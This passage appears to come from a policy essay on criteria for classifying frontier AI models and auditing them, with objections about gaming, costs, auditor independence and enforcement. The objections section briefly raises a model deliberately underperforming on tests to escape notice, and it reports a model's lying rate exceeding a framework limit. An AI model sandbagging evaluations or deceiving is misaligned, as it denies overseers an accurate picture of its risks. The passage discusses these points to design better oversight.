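The result means that the company would have had to publish a full report or a reasoned exemption at launch. It doesn't mean that any of the models was dangerous. None of the first three companies broke these rules, because the rules did not exist.

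OpenAI's claim about GPT-4.1's coding is enough to classify the model as frontier without an estimate of training compute. The index trigger supports the same classification, because GPT-4.1 clearly beat a version of GPT-4o that was less than six months old. OpenAI would still have had a fair chance of getting an exemption based on o3.

The Deep Think update is the clearest case. Google DeepMind said on the day of the release that it was "pushing the frontier of intelligence", in a post that TestingCatalog quoted. The large gain over Gemini 3 Pro would have required a new full test whether or not Google considered Deep Think a new model. An auditor would still have to check whether Google had finished its safety tests by 12 February.

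Grok Code Fast 1 is the most borderline case. Microsoft's *Grok Code Fast 1*, a page in its model catalogue, describes xAI's models in general as pushing the frontier but says that this one gives up broad reasoning for speed and low cost. This description is too vague to count as a claim about the model. The model qualifies as frontier because its rate of lying exceeded the limit in xAI's own framework. If the danger trigger covered only capabilities, whether the model qualified would depend on unpublished facts, such as its training compute.

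According to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company tested the model before release for potential abuse, worrying tendencies and abilities with both harmless and harmful uses. Frontier status might therefore not have added much testing, but it would have forced xAI to argue for a coding exemption in advance. Microsoft also reviewed the model and found it less safe than others it had evaluated and offered through the same service, which suggests that the argument deserved scrutiny.

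The open-weight model qualifies because it would beat the best model of a year earlier. At the latest growth rate METR reported, its time horizon would be roughly a third of the leader's. After release, outsiders could count its parameters and run their own tests for danger, but nobody could recall the copies, so the developer would need to finish the full test and settle any exemption before publishing the weights. Brundage and colleagues designed their audits mainly for closed models, so open-weight models need their own rules, particularly for companies that later modify the weights.

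### Objections to the criteria

A developer could game the index to avoid frontier status by testing its model with few tools or little computing time. The best defence is to let outsiders run the tests too and to use the highest credible score. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* also suggests that independent bodies keep some test questions secret. A low score would not exempt a company whose advertising or danger tests met another trigger. But a developer could still escape notice if it trained an efficient model, advertised it modestly and tested it weakly. A model that deliberately performed badly in tests could also escape notice.

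Companies have legitimate reasons to protect model weights and security plans. A competitor could use leaked training methods, and an attacker could use a detailed account of a model's weaknesses. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before it became law lets a company require auditors to work on its premises and restrict their notes. It also gives auditors unredacted copies of the documents the company publishes. Google's pilot shows that some tests need even less exposure. Still, each additional person with access could leak information, and the public must take the auditor's word for anything that stays secret.

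The cost to small developers is a stronger objection. An AAL-1 audit would cost a company with $500 million in revenue between 0.06% and 0.12% of that revenue, but a company with $5 million would spend 6% to 12%. Brundage and colleagues accept that some startups might give up on launching a product. Weil and colleagues suggest lighter duties or exemptions for groups such as small businesses. A small developer could register its tests and publish a short report, while the agency paid for any audit. Registration could still slow small developers down, since *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that preregistration can lengthen projects and add stress, although researchers generally recommend it. A dangerous model also needs the same thorough testing whether a small or a large company builds it.

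The criteria will also include many harmless models, because a model needs to meet only one trigger. If each of the four triggers wrongly included 5% of harmless models and their errors were independent, together they would include 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. In practice the errors would overlap, so the figure would be lower. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the compute trigger alone would add roughly 40 models in 2027. Quick exemptions would remove many of these, but someone has to review the exemptions, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that there are only a few hundred dedicated safety evaluators worldwide. A government that can't pay for enough reviewers should raise the compute threshold before it weakens the danger trigger.

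Auditors who depend on the companies they audit have a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues point to financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when paying clients could expect approval with little scrutiny. The Illinois text bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer or receiving payment that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to please it. It would be better for an agency to assign auditors and pay them from a levy on the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues list levies and payment by insurers among the alternatives, but say there is little evidence about how well any of them works.

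The last objection is that nobody will enforce the register. The US register of clinical trials is missing many results, which shows how easily a register can go unenforced. Making registration a condition of something developers want is more promising than fines. Medical journals did this when they refused to publish unregistered trials. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules. Independent leaderboards could also exclude unregistered models. Large companies would probably comply with both requirements. A developer that sold nothing to governments and didn't care about rankings could ignore both, and only an agency willing to use its legal powers could do much about that.
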